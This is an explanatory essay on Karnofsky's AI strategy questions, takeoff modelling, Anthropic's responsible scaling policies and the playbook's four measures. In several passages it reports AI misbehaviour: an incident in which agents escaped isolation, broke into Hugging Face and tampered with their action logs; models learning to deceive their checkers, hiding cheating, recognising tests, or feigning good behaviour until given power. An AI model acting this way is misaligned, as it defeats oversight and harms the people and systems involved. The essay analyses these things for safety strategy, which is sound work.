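| Takeoff | Will takeoff be fast or slow? | Whether to focus on AI companies and alignment or on better institutions in general |
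| Takeoff | How should funders concerned with the long-term future invest? | Where to put tens of billions of dollars |

The difficulty of alignment matters so much because it affects whether it is better to help careful developers get ahead or to campaign for caution. Helping careful developers can speed up the race and leave everyone less time for safety. Campaigning for caution can slow those same developers most, since they are the ones who listen. If alignment is very hard, the extra time is worth the risk that careful developers fall behind, but if it is fairly easy, who builds advanced AI first matters more.

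Karnofsky considered alignment research well-scoped if researchers could join it without sharing an unusual worldview or guessing at someone else's unstated intuitions, and if it was relevant to the hardest and most important parts of the problem. He thought a vanishingly small share of existing research met both conditions. Without more of it, a funder could only ask for work "aimed at AI safety", which gives applicants little guidance. A billion-dollar prize needed an even clearer aim, because it would pull people away from other work and the funder might soon realise it should have rewarded something else.

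In the strategy group, the question about long-run outcomes includes how much worse a world run by misaligned AI would be than a large but mediocre human civilisation. Karnofsky hoped for a set of compromise values that people with different ethical views could all benefit from acting on. For the realistic best case, he assumed that alignment had proved easy and cheap and that the leading companies wanted what was best for the world. Even then he found the next steps daunting. For example, if people could create digital minds with interests of their own, someone would have to decide who should have the right to create them and whether those minds should vote. He also wanted a plan that its supporters could announce without making enemies, which would rule out a developer's plan to impose a world government by force.

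### One question worked through

For each question, an appendix gives a use for the answer, a possible approach and an estimate of who was working on it. On the question about experimental results, for example, Karnofsky was bothered that he couldn't easily describe even an imaginary experiment that would make him confident an AI system was safe.

He suggests starting with a deliberately naive proposal. Researchers train a language model to give answers that people rate, after a quick look, as helpful, honest and harmless. Other people then spend much longer checking the answers. If they agree with the quick ratings, that is some evidence that training a model to look honest makes it honest.

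The next step is to write down in detail what is wrong with the proposal, then design a better one and criticise that too. The appendix leaves these criticisms to the researcher. One is that a model might fool the careful raters as well. A second version could use questions whose answers the experimenters know and the raters don't, but it would still test only what somebody already knows, and the greatest danger comes from AI that knows more than anyone. As the proposals improve, the researcher rereads the main arguments about alignment and asks how much each possible result would affect those arguments.

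Karnofsky would have counted it as progress if optimists and pessimists agreed in advance on an experimental result that should change their minds, even if the experiment was unrealistic. It would be further progress if someone could run the experiment. Funders could then pay for it or, if AI wasn't yet capable enough, pay forecasters to predict the result. He knew of fewer than ten people who were highly focused on the question or likely to produce noticeable insights within about a year. Many researchers ran experiments to build data and intuitions, but they didn't argue in advance that the results should change anyone's view of the overall difficulty.

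*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) later tested a related approach. To find informative questions about AI risk, it asked experts which events would change their estimates, and by how much. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent, and thinks a warning sign has a 20 per cent chance of appearing and would raise their estimate to 30 per cent. To be consistent, they must lower it to 5 per cent if the sign doesn't appear, since 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. A question is of little use if either answer would leave the estimate near 10 per cent. One candidate question, from the comments under Karnofsky's list, was whether an AI system would steal at least $10 million.

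### What "actionable" means

Karnofsky called a question actionable if a convincing answer would redirect a great deal of money or many people. The question about investments is the simplest case. An extra percentage point of return on $10 billion is $100 million a year, or $1 billion over ten years before compounding. By this standard, whether a question is actionable depends partly on who could act on the answer, which would be worth much less if no large funder were ready to do so.

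Many researchers preferred narrower studies that others could build on, such as examining a historical case or clarifying a term. Karnofsky thought this reasonable, especially as practice. But he saw an advantage in directly tackling the question one most wants answered, because it teaches a researcher to skip details that wouldn't change the conclusion.

Karnofsky's example was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, which estimated when transformative AI would arrive. It used biology, mainly the human brain, to estimate how much computing power it would take to train such a system, then estimated when developers could afford it. A narrower study might have covered only trends in the cost of computing, or only the abilities of animals. According to Karnofsky, Cotra's report covered many such subjects briefly and some of them badly, but other people then wrote reports on the weak parts.

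Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, was one of those who built on it. His *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) kept Cotra's estimates of training requirements but allowed for higher spending and for AI speeding up its own development. This moved the median date for AI able to do nearly all cognitive work from 2053 to 2043. The ten-year shift shows how uncertain the first answer was, but also how much a rough but complete answer helps others see what to improve.

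### Fewer than 20 people

Karnofsky estimated that fewer than 20 people worked full-time on questions like these at organisations with more than one person. He left out independent researchers, who were harder to count. The estimate was an overall impression and depends on a narrow definition of the work. Many institutions seemed interested in the questions, but he thought their constraints and habits kept them from tackling the most important versions.

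The shortage looks more severe when the questions are considered individually. Karnofsky knew of no ongoing work on which early uses of AI would matter most. He also hadn't seen a plausible proposal for what an AI company should generally do when it gets close to transformative AI, and at most a handful of people were trying to produce one within a year.

Since he didn't want capable people to rule themselves out for lack of credentials, Karnofsky proposed a test in stages, each costing more than the last:

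1. Imagine having a free day tomorrow and some background knowledge. Can you picture yourself working on the question for most of the day?
2. Read enough to start thinking and writing about it, without trying to read everything.
3. Take a day off and see whether you manage at least two hours of focused work.
4. Find four weeks and aim for at least 60 hours, or three hours a day for five days a week.
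5. Spend several months writing a rough draft that argues for one useful point, then ask others for feedback.

He expected most people to stop during the first three stages, before they had to leave a job. The early stages test motivation much better than judgment, because nobody knows the right answers. Someone could enjoy 60 hours of work on alignment and still reach a bad conclusion. Only the feedback on the draft begins to test judgment, and the people giving it don't know the answers either.

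A commenter who was considering a grant programme for this research had met many people who supported the idea but few who had put substantial effort into the questions. At least one person did start on them, commenting that they would examine whether interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) was the kind of well-scoped research Karnofsky wanted, and later linking to two essays on it.

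### How fast takeoff will be

The question about takeoff has received some of the most detailed answers. In 2022 Karnofsky described three possibilities. AI might go from not very capable to able to take over the world within weeks. The world might take 5 to 10 years to go from much like today's to one whose economy at least doubles every year. Or clear, widely accepted signs might appear well over a decade before any point of no return. Davidson was already working on the question at Open Philanthropy.

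Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He measured the gap in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. His best guess was that training the more capable AI would take 10,000 times as much, but he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times was plausible.

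He then estimated how quickly developers would cover that distance. A simple calculation from human investment alone gave about 8 years, and a more careful one gave about 12. When he added AI's help with research and its effects on the economy, the figure fell to about 5. He then ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs and got a median of about 3 years. After adjusting for what the model left out, he also put his own median at 3 years, with about a one in five chance of 10 years or more. Readers can try other assumptions in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* by Epoch AI, the research group that coded the model.

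The model doesn't account for limits on data or delays between developing and deploying AI. It also can't predict when AI will become good at deceiving people, which may matter more to a safety planner than the share of tasks AI can automate.

Later work concentrated on whether AI's contribution to AI research could keep accelerating progress by itself. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded that it could if AI automated the research. In September 2026, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out the condition for this in terms of how much faster researchers improve algorithms when existing algorithms get 1 per cent better. There are two effects to add together. One is direct: past progress can make the next improvement easier or harder to find. The other runs through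 AI, since better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI does more research. In their notation:

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

Here *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms, Ȧ is the rate at which it improves, and *C* is the capability of AI. Each ε is the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1 per cent. If the direct effect were 0.5 and the effect through AI were 0.3, the total would be 0.8, and progress would slow unless people kept adding researchers or computing power. If the effect through AI rose to 0.6, the total would be 1.1, and progress would speed up even if people added neither.

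Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI progress would keep speeding itself up if each one-point rise on an index of AI capability made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. The actual figure had been around 9 per cent since AI coding agents appeared, and was rising. The calculation is rough because companies have published little of the necessary data.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers what would happen after full automation. Estimates from three fields of AI research suggest that the growing supply of AI labour would more than make up for ideas becoming harder to find. If nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. This is compatible with the 9 per cent figure, which describes research that people still partly do themselves. But a shortage of computing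 power might prevent the acceleration if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

These findings are not fully independent, since Davidson and Daniel Eth also co-wrote the Chan paper, which has 22 authors. But the question has become much easier to investigate. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Trying to answer the question has also produced a new intermediate goal. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures, along with how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI.

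### What became of three other questions

Open Philanthropy ran a prize contest to get help estimating how difficult alignment is, or at least how much danger results from that difficulty. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) offered $225,000 for essays that might change the organisation's views on when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reported 135 submissions. In the forum discussion of that announcement, a reader asked how the contest had affected Open Philanthropy's views, and Schukraft replied that the winning entries hadn't changed the judges' minds very much. The reader had inferred from the choice of winners that Open Philanthropy was now less worried about AI, but the judges had been looking for the best challenges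 to their own views. If good essays barely change the views of a funder that is willing to be persuaded, best-guess answers may redirect less money than Karnofsky hoped.

Researchers still disagree about how hard alignment is, but they now have more evidence. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The incident shows that containment failed, but not whether better training would have prevented the behaviour.

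Karnofsky asked what should happen, in a realistic best case, once alignment is solved. The six stories in *What success looks like* mostly describe how the world might avoid disaster long enough to solve it. A reader pointed out that well-intentioned developers could succeed at alignment and still have no idea what to do with their AI. The authors replied that covering every problem would have made the post much longer. The reasoning in *Which questions can't we punt* implies that much of what comes after alignment can wait for AI-assisted researchers. Karnofsky didn't want to rely on asking AI what to do, partly because it might be wise to build AI that is too narrow to answer.

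Almost four years later, the question of which early uses of AI will matter most had still received relatively little attention, according to the research organisation Forethought. Its paper *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) compares three possible orders of events. If AI changes little before it suddenly begins improving itself, people should prepare to automate safety research. If it first transforms the economy, governments will need rules for AI agents and ways to keep power from concentrating. If it first changes how people find information and make decisions, planners should prepare for ambitious international coordination, which may become possible.

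Forethought also treats the order as something people can influence. For example, funders could speed up the development of coordination tools so that they arrive before more dangerous AI. By September 2026 there was some evidence that AI research might be automated before most other work. Chan and colleagues expected this because AI research is largely digital, its success is often easy to measure, and companies have a strong commercial reason to automate it.

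### Open Philanthropy's other question lists

Open Philanthropy had published an earlier list with a broader purpose. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Technical and Philosophical Questions That Might Affect Our Grantmaking*, addressed scholars who might help it decide how to give across all its causes. He grouped the questions under five themes:

- how to compare the value of grants in different causes
- how to decide under different kinds of uncertainty
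- how to divide money among different worldviews
- how to coordinate with other donors
- which beings matter morally, and how much

One problem under the theme of coordination arises when two donors would each pay for the same project, which gives each a reason to hide their plans and wait for the other. A solution would help a funder of malaria nets as much as a funder of AI safety. Muehlhauser started from the decisions a funder has to make, whereas Karnofsky started from one outcome he wanted to bring about.

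Open Philanthropy's *Social science research we'd like to see on global health* lists questions on which evidence could affect the organization's grants. Open Philanthropy invited readers to send relevant research but was not actively funding work on the questions. Karnofsky, by contrast, hoped to explore grants or prizes for people who worked on his questions.

By 2025 Open Philanthropy was asking for more specific research. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* lists research areas, chosen with technical advisers, where Open Philanthropy thought money could do a lot to clarify or reduce the risk of misaligned AI. The list resembles an answer to Karnofsky's question about well-scoped research, and Open Philanthropy produced it before anyone had settled how hard alignment would be.

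## Karnofsky's 2023 playbook and what became of it

In June 2023, sixteen months after he published his research questions, Karnofsky still couldn't say how hard alignment would be. But people sometimes asked him what the plan was for avoiding a catastrophe, and he answered with *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction*. It recommends four kinds of work that could start before anyone answered those questions: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful and careful AI company, and information security.

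### A plan and a playbook

Karnofsky used the word "plan" for what people need when they will almost certainly fail by default and can succeed only by making several things happen that otherwise wouldn't. His example is starting a company. Nobody ends up with a company by doing nothing, and a founder who finds investors and staff but never has anything to sell has still failed.

In sport, a playbook is a collection of moves that a team has practised. The coach can try several and make more use of the ones that work. Any success with one of Karnofsky's favourite measures helps, and more success helps more, even if people badly neglect the others. Items in a playbook are contributions that improve the odds of success, whereas items in a plan are requirements for it.

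Whether a playbook is enough depends on what would happen by default. Karnofsky thought humanity had a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if AI safety stayed a small field and made no surprising discoveries, an outcome he called "success without dignity". Someone who expects almost certain disaster needs a plan rather than a playbook, and would think the four measures fell far short. Karnofsky knew that many of his readers held this view, but he couldn't see why they were so confident. He published the playbook partly so that they could point to the step they disagreed with.

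Karnofsky also thought most people could reasonably choose whichever measure suited them best. That would be poor advice under a plan, because even the least popular job would need someone to do it.

### Success in two phases

Karnofsky derived the measures from a two-phase picture of success, in which developers first solve the initial alignment problem and the world then deals with the deployment problem. He hoped that "safe actors" would join forces until they outnumbered the unsafe ones and could slow or stop them. A developer might count as safe because it was careful, or just because alignment had turned out to take little effort.

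Safe AI could do much of the work in the second phase. Its developers could run many copies to study alignment, monitor other systems and show careless companies how dangerous their AI was. A small lead might therefore grow. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky spoke of getting millions of person-years of work from a few months. Four million copies working at human speed for three months would produce one million person-years.

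Alignment research makes the first safe system possible, and a careful company might be the one to build it. Security stops others from stealing that system, and standards restrain those who would deploy a less safe one.

### Alignment research

A small success in alignment research could be decisive if the first powerful systems are fairly easy to align. Developers train AI partly by rewarding good results. If a system can earn the reward by fooling the people who check its work, training may teach it to fool them. Karnofsky thought modest improvements in checking might remove most opportunities to do this. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

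One convincing demonstration of deception could also strengthen the case for standards. Karnofsky imagined a system that misbehaved at first and then seemed cured by further training. Researchers would look inside it and find that it was still checking every situation for a chance to misbehave unnoticed.

A large success would be a technique that aligns AI far more capable than people and costs so little that any company would use it. Aligned systems might then greatly outnumber misaligned ones even if the other three measures went badly. Karnofsky didn't expect such a technique soon.

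The main objection is that AI may become much more capable than its supervisors before they have any practice with aligned systems of human ability. Karnofsky found this plausible but saw no reason to think it more likely than not. He also pointed out that a feedback loop in AI research might mainly produce more AIs of roughly human ability, or it might produce much more capable ones. He thought the first would be easier to handle.

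By late 2026 there was more reason to worry about speed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before (say, an 81-fold gain instead of a ninefold one). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Even a doubled pace is far slower than a leap past human ability within weeks, but it leaves less time for practice.

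Alignment research has become more experimental, as Karnofsky hoped. He told 80,000 Hours that the work used to be almost entirely theoretical, because no AI was capable enough to be interesting. Researchers can now deliberately train a model to behave badly, then test whether a method detects or corrects the behavior. They can also see whether a model cheats less on its tasks after a change in training. Karnofsky acknowledged that the change might only teach the model to hide its cheating, though he thought current models were unreliable enough for researchers to put some limits on that possibility.

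Nobody has found a cheap alignment technique that works at any level of ability. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that developers might end up able to make only an educated guess about the risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company hasn't noticed. It combines four arguments, based on the company's experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the kind of training it used, and the results of its alignment tests. Two of the four support only the conclusion that hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

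Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they don't all fail for the same reason. But the company also warns that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That would weaken the latest test results and much of what it thinks it knows about earlier models.

### Standards and monitoring

The playbook illustrates standards with a deliberately crude example. Suppose a test suggests that an AI system could survive on its own if it had its own weights, with thousands of copies that control tens of millions of dollars and that a few private companies couldn't shut down. The developer then can't deploy the system or train a much larger one until it has given strong assurances. Outside testers must have tried to break into the company, and the developer must have explained publicly why it believes the system is aligned.

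The standard would be voluntary and easy to game, and a company could abandon it as long as it said so. Karnofsky still expected it to make leading companies more careful. Once several had signed up, the rest might find it harder to attract staff and customers.

If the voluntary standard were a large success, it would create a profession of evaluators and auditors. Governments would hire them and copy their methods into law. The United States might then enforce the rules abroad without a treaty, by threatening sanctions or even using cyberattacks. Building dangerous AI would still be possible, but slow and risky.

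Critics replied that standards would slow cautious companies and let less cautious ones overtake them. Karnofsky called this a serious risk. He hoped that careless companies would have trouble recruiting, and that regulation would eventually bind everyone.

A note to the playbook quotes the researcher Carl Shulman on why rules that cover only some developers gain so little time. Effective compute grows at least fourfold a year, so a developer with a sixteenth of the leaders' resources can reach their present level within two years, since 4 × 4 = 16. If the rules covered everyone except a developer with a sixty-fourth of those resources, the delay would be three years. Each extra year of delay requires cutting the resources left outside the rules by another factor of four. Shulman thought even a delay of months could be worthwhile if people used it to find a better solution.

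### How companies and lawmakers took up the idea

In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, to turn the idea into responsible scaling policies. In such a policy, a company states which safeguards it will apply when its AI reaches given capabilities. For example, a company might promise to make its AI hard to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring its restrictions, if the AI could help an ordinary person make a biological weapon.

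Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI. Karnofsky had predicted a cascade like the one in animal welfare, where food companies promised one after another to buy only cage-free eggs. He told 80,000 Hours that companies had kept perhaps half of those pledges, or somewhat more.

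He reviewed the policies in that interview and again in his February 2026 essay. By then he was partly judging his own work, because he had joined Anthropic, where he focused mainly on its policy and led its rewrite.

Karnofsky's best evidence that the policies work comes from inside Anthropic. Soon after the company adopted its policy, the security team said it couldn't meet the requirements without more people, and it got them. The policy also pushed researchers to develop Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons. Running the filters required cooperation from many departments with other priorities, including those that handle customers' complaints about wrongly blocked requests. Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have achieved this without something like the policy, though he isn't sure it deserved so much of the company's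 effort.

The policies also gave lawmakers a model. Williams and Freund name California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act as laws that built on them. Karnofsky thought having such a policy was a substantial part of what the most promising laws required. But in February 2026 he saw no law that came close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. He found that policymakers cared a great deal about whether a safeguard would slow the industry, and were more willing to require what companies already did. He had once hoped regulation would require at least what companies did voluntarily, but so far it seems to require no more than that.

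The worst problems came from promises that Anthropic couldn't keep. Its policy implied that it would have to protect its most capable models from state-backed attackers, and its leaders thought AI might well reach that level of capability within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the protection ready by then unless Anthropic paused development, perhaps for years, or slowed it almost as much.

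This also put pressure on the company's risk assessments. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed the line, it would have to stop or slow down, so it had a strong reason to conclude that the model hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't think it made any unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure himself. He concluded that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, just as he runs five kilometres faster when trying to beat his own record than when trying to beat the world record.

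### The end of the promise to pause

Many people had understood the policy as a promise that Anthropic would pause even if nobody else did. They had good reason to, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called it a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

Karnofsky says a pause by one company was never a main goal. METR's 2023 description of the idea allowed a company to continue if its rivals were pressing ahead and it had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger, as long as it said openly that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first version had a narrower exception for an "extreme emergency". The second extended it to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

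But the playbook's example also forbade any significant scaling without strong assurances. A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an earlier description in which companies would delay development "if needed", and thought it would be odd if this silently excluded cases where other companies didn't delay. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression.

Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. Its thresholds show how much the two sets of safeguards differ.

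| When AI can do this | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain its existing filters, access controls and security | Show that neither use nor theft of the model makes a catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new types | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Make even well-funded attackers unlikely to succeed |
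| Sabotage important work in ways that make a later catastrophe likelier | Report on the AI's abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the risk | Show that the AI won't do this |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and publish reports with outside review | Protect against leading states and the company's own staff, including its chief executive |

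The new policy also requires regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of non-binding goals. One goal was to build an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in Anthropic's reward programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. That fits Karnofsky's view of achievable goals, though Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had been met.

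In an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more positively. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred honesty to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also valued the Risk Reports, which cover some models used only internally. However, a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously. It would have much less effect for Anthropic to report that the risk is unacceptable and then justify going ahead.

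Karnofsky doubts that a pause would have had that effect either, because the evidence is likely to remain unclear for a long time. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks that if a company stopped at such a point, people would accuse it of crying wolf. But if clear evidence arrives only with the disaster, the same reasoning could apply throughout the dangerous period.

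Others saw the change as a broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats it as a matter of trust and says the company abandoned many earlier commitments. Yudkowsky, quoted in the same piece, said he had never trusted the policy and asked people who were surprised to learn from it. One reader who was willing to do so asked where he had made that prediction in advance.

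### A successful, careful AI company

Karnofsky called helping an AI company the trickiest measure in the playbook and the one with the most downside. He also has a conflict of interest on this measure because he is married to Anthropic's president, who owned significant shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI when he wrote the playbook. He told 80,000 Hours that he took his job at Anthropic in 2025 partly because nobody would have considered him neutral at a non-profit either, "and rightly so".

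A small success would be a company that is reasonably competitive but cares much more about alignment than its rivals do. It could spend some of its profits on safety and work out practices for others to copy. People worried about AI could gain experience there and later use it in government or at other companies. Karnofsky thought such a company needn't speed up AI very much, because it could make large profits without releasing anything more advanced than its competitors had.

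A lead of several months would be a large success. The company could use that time to have its AI do alignment research or, if this proved impossible, to produce convincing demonstrations of the danger.

The main objection is that an AI company can do almost unlimited harm, and outsiders can't reliably tell whether its leaders will hold back. Until AI becomes extremely dangerous, leaders can always argue that they must move fast now to have influence later. Karnofsky had no sure remedy. He said people who help a company stay in the race need to judge its leaders well, and he thought prevailing opinions about which companies were more responsible were at least somewhat informative.

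He had a firmer answer to the charge that working at such a company is wrong in itself. Littering is wrong partly because everyone would be better off if nobody did it. Karnofsky thinks working at an AI company is different because many of the people building AI don't believe it is dangerous or don't mind the danger. If everyone who shared his concerns stayed away from AI companies, he expects progress would slow only slightly and the remaining developers would be less careful.

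By 2025 Karnofsky thought Anthropic had done better than he expected at being both competitive and careful. He described three ways for it to reduce risk: making safeguards cheap enough for other companies to adopt, attracting talented people who prefer a responsible employer, and telling the world what its models can do. He didn't think everyone should work there, and he warned against trusting any company because of one promise. He said people could look at a company's decisions as a whole, or do good work on AI safety without trusting any company.

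Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives an example of the second method in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. Anthropic has also accepted some commercial losses. According to Constantin's *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (2026), Amodei said the company had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control.

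Anthropic no longer meets the condition Karnofsky relied on in 2023. He had argued that the company would barely speed up AI if it stayed behind the most advanced releases. Karpf (2026) says in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is now winning the race. Amodei writes that his strategy works better when Anthropic is ahead, and admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. The benefit of influencing other companies therefore now comes with acceleration that Karnofsky had expected a careful company to avoid.

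The large success also looks unlikely. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead to spend on alignment research, whereas Karnofsky hoped for several months. With so little time, Anthropic would have to choose its experiments very well.

### The case against the careful company

Anthropic's critics can make a strong argument without accusing anyone there of insincerity. The company speeds up a technology that its leaders consider dangerous. It justifies this by saying that it can do good with its lead and is willing to hold back. But the lead may be too short to use, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause as it was becoming hard to keep. Its stated reason was that other companies would continue, which will probably still be true when its systems are more dangerous.

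When 80,000 Hours asked for questions before the 2025 interview, the most popular was which capabilities would make Anthropic stop. Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, said he would decide based not on capability but on whether an AI able to do unlimited harm showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve. But in the same interview he said an AI planning to take over might do best by behaving perfectly until people had put it in charge of nearly everything. In that case, the signs he is waiting for might never appear.

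In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2026), president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says he isn't certain whether it can be morally right to build superintelligence because others would do it less safely. But he thinks anyone who takes on that responsibility must do everything in their power to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary, and he argues that Anthropic falls short of this.

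Some critics object to Anthropic's reputation for safety. In November 2026, ahead of the company's sale of shares to the public, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused it of using its image as a safe company to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed. Other signatories include Soares and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development, so the signatories disagree about how dangerous AI is, but they all object that Anthropic's reputation gives it power it hasn't earned.

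Some of the criticism has come from inside AI companies. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and accused the industry of recklessly rushing to build self-improving AI, according to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives': AI researcher quits Anthropic* (2026). Amodei said in an interview that Coxon's concerns weren't mainly about Anthropic. Soares reports that Coxon rejected this almost immediately.

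Anthropic has begun to do some of what its critics ask. In June it urged AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown, as Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (2026). It has since started working with outside evaluators with access similar to employees'. In November Amodei proposed a law that would limit how fast AI can improve itself and let governments influence the pace of development. But in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz doubted whether the company's earlier, leaked draft bill would have been better than no law, because it would have overridden so many state laws. He thinks Anthropic may be the best of the existing companies and still not good enough.

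Much of this dispute depends on whether other developers would slow down if everyone did. Anthropic's policy cites a "collective action problem", which suggests they might. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of that policy, says the race isn't a coordination problem, because some companies would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. If other developers would slow down together, Anthropic's willingness to stop could be useful in negotiations. But if Karnofsky is right, only governments can slow the most reckless developers, and the company should put much of its effort into getting strong laws passed. Karpf notes that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably when Amodei called for slower development in September. This is some evidence against Karnofsky's view, though they gave up nothing by saying so.

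### Information security

A small success in security would make stealing a model slower and less reliable. Karnofsky also thought in 2023 that a thief might need the software and working methods the company had built around the model, as well as the weights. An agreement on standards could add a threat of retaliation.

Karnofsky saw almost no way for security to be a large success. The one he could think of, which he called somewhat far-fetched, was an environment secure enough to contain misaligned AI more capable than people. Ordinary security keeps an AI system in its developer's hands, which helps only if the developer uses the system safely.

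Karnofsky rejected two objections he had heard, that protection against theft was hopeless and that AI companies could simply hire ordinary security professionals. He was fairly hopeful even about defence against states.

By February 2026 Karnofsky was much less optimistic about defending against the strongest attackers. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that if the best-equipped states made a company's model weights a top target, the company would need extreme security measures, which it couldn't adopt in the near term while still developing AI quickly. He cited the research organisation RAND, which ranks security in five levels and considers the highest impossible at present. Anthropic's policy now includes the fourth level only as a recommendation for the industry.

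Anthropic did improve its security. It worked hard to limit how fast data can leave its systems, which makes large files such as model weights harder to steal. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that the focus on weights drew attention away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would protect against a wider range of attacks. He takes some responsibility for that focus. In 2025 he also stressed the danger that someone might secretly alter a model during training so that it served them instead of its developer. Preventing theft doesn't prevent this, since the attacker could be an employee who never steals the weights.

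His later view of security also makes the four measures look less independent than they did in the playbook. A leading AI company has the models that states most want to steal, and protecting them adequately would slow the company down.

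## Necessary steps, alternative routes and partial help

If protecting its models slows a careful company down, progress on one of Karnofsky's four measures means less progress on another. How much this matters depends on how the items on a list combine. They may all be necessary, as flour, eggs and a working oven are for baking a cake. They may be alternatives, like a spare key, a locksmith and an open window for someone locked out of a house. Or each may help on its own, as a seat belt, good brakes and a lower speed each make a driver safer. People who agree on every item on a list for a safe AI transition can still disagree about how the items combine, and they will then disagree about how likely success is and what to work on next.

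### When every item is necessary

Suppose the transition goes well only if every item on a list succeeds, and success with one item doesn't affect the chances of another. If the items' chances are p₁ to pₙ, the chance of overall success is their product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a plan requires five items and each independently has a 0.8 chance of being achieved, the chance of achieving all five is 0.33. (These numbers are illustrations, not estimates.) A planner who feels fairly confident about each item should therefore still expect to fail. If the planner has overlooked a sixth required item with a chance of 0.5, the true figure is 0.16, and progress on the other five would not reveal the mistake.

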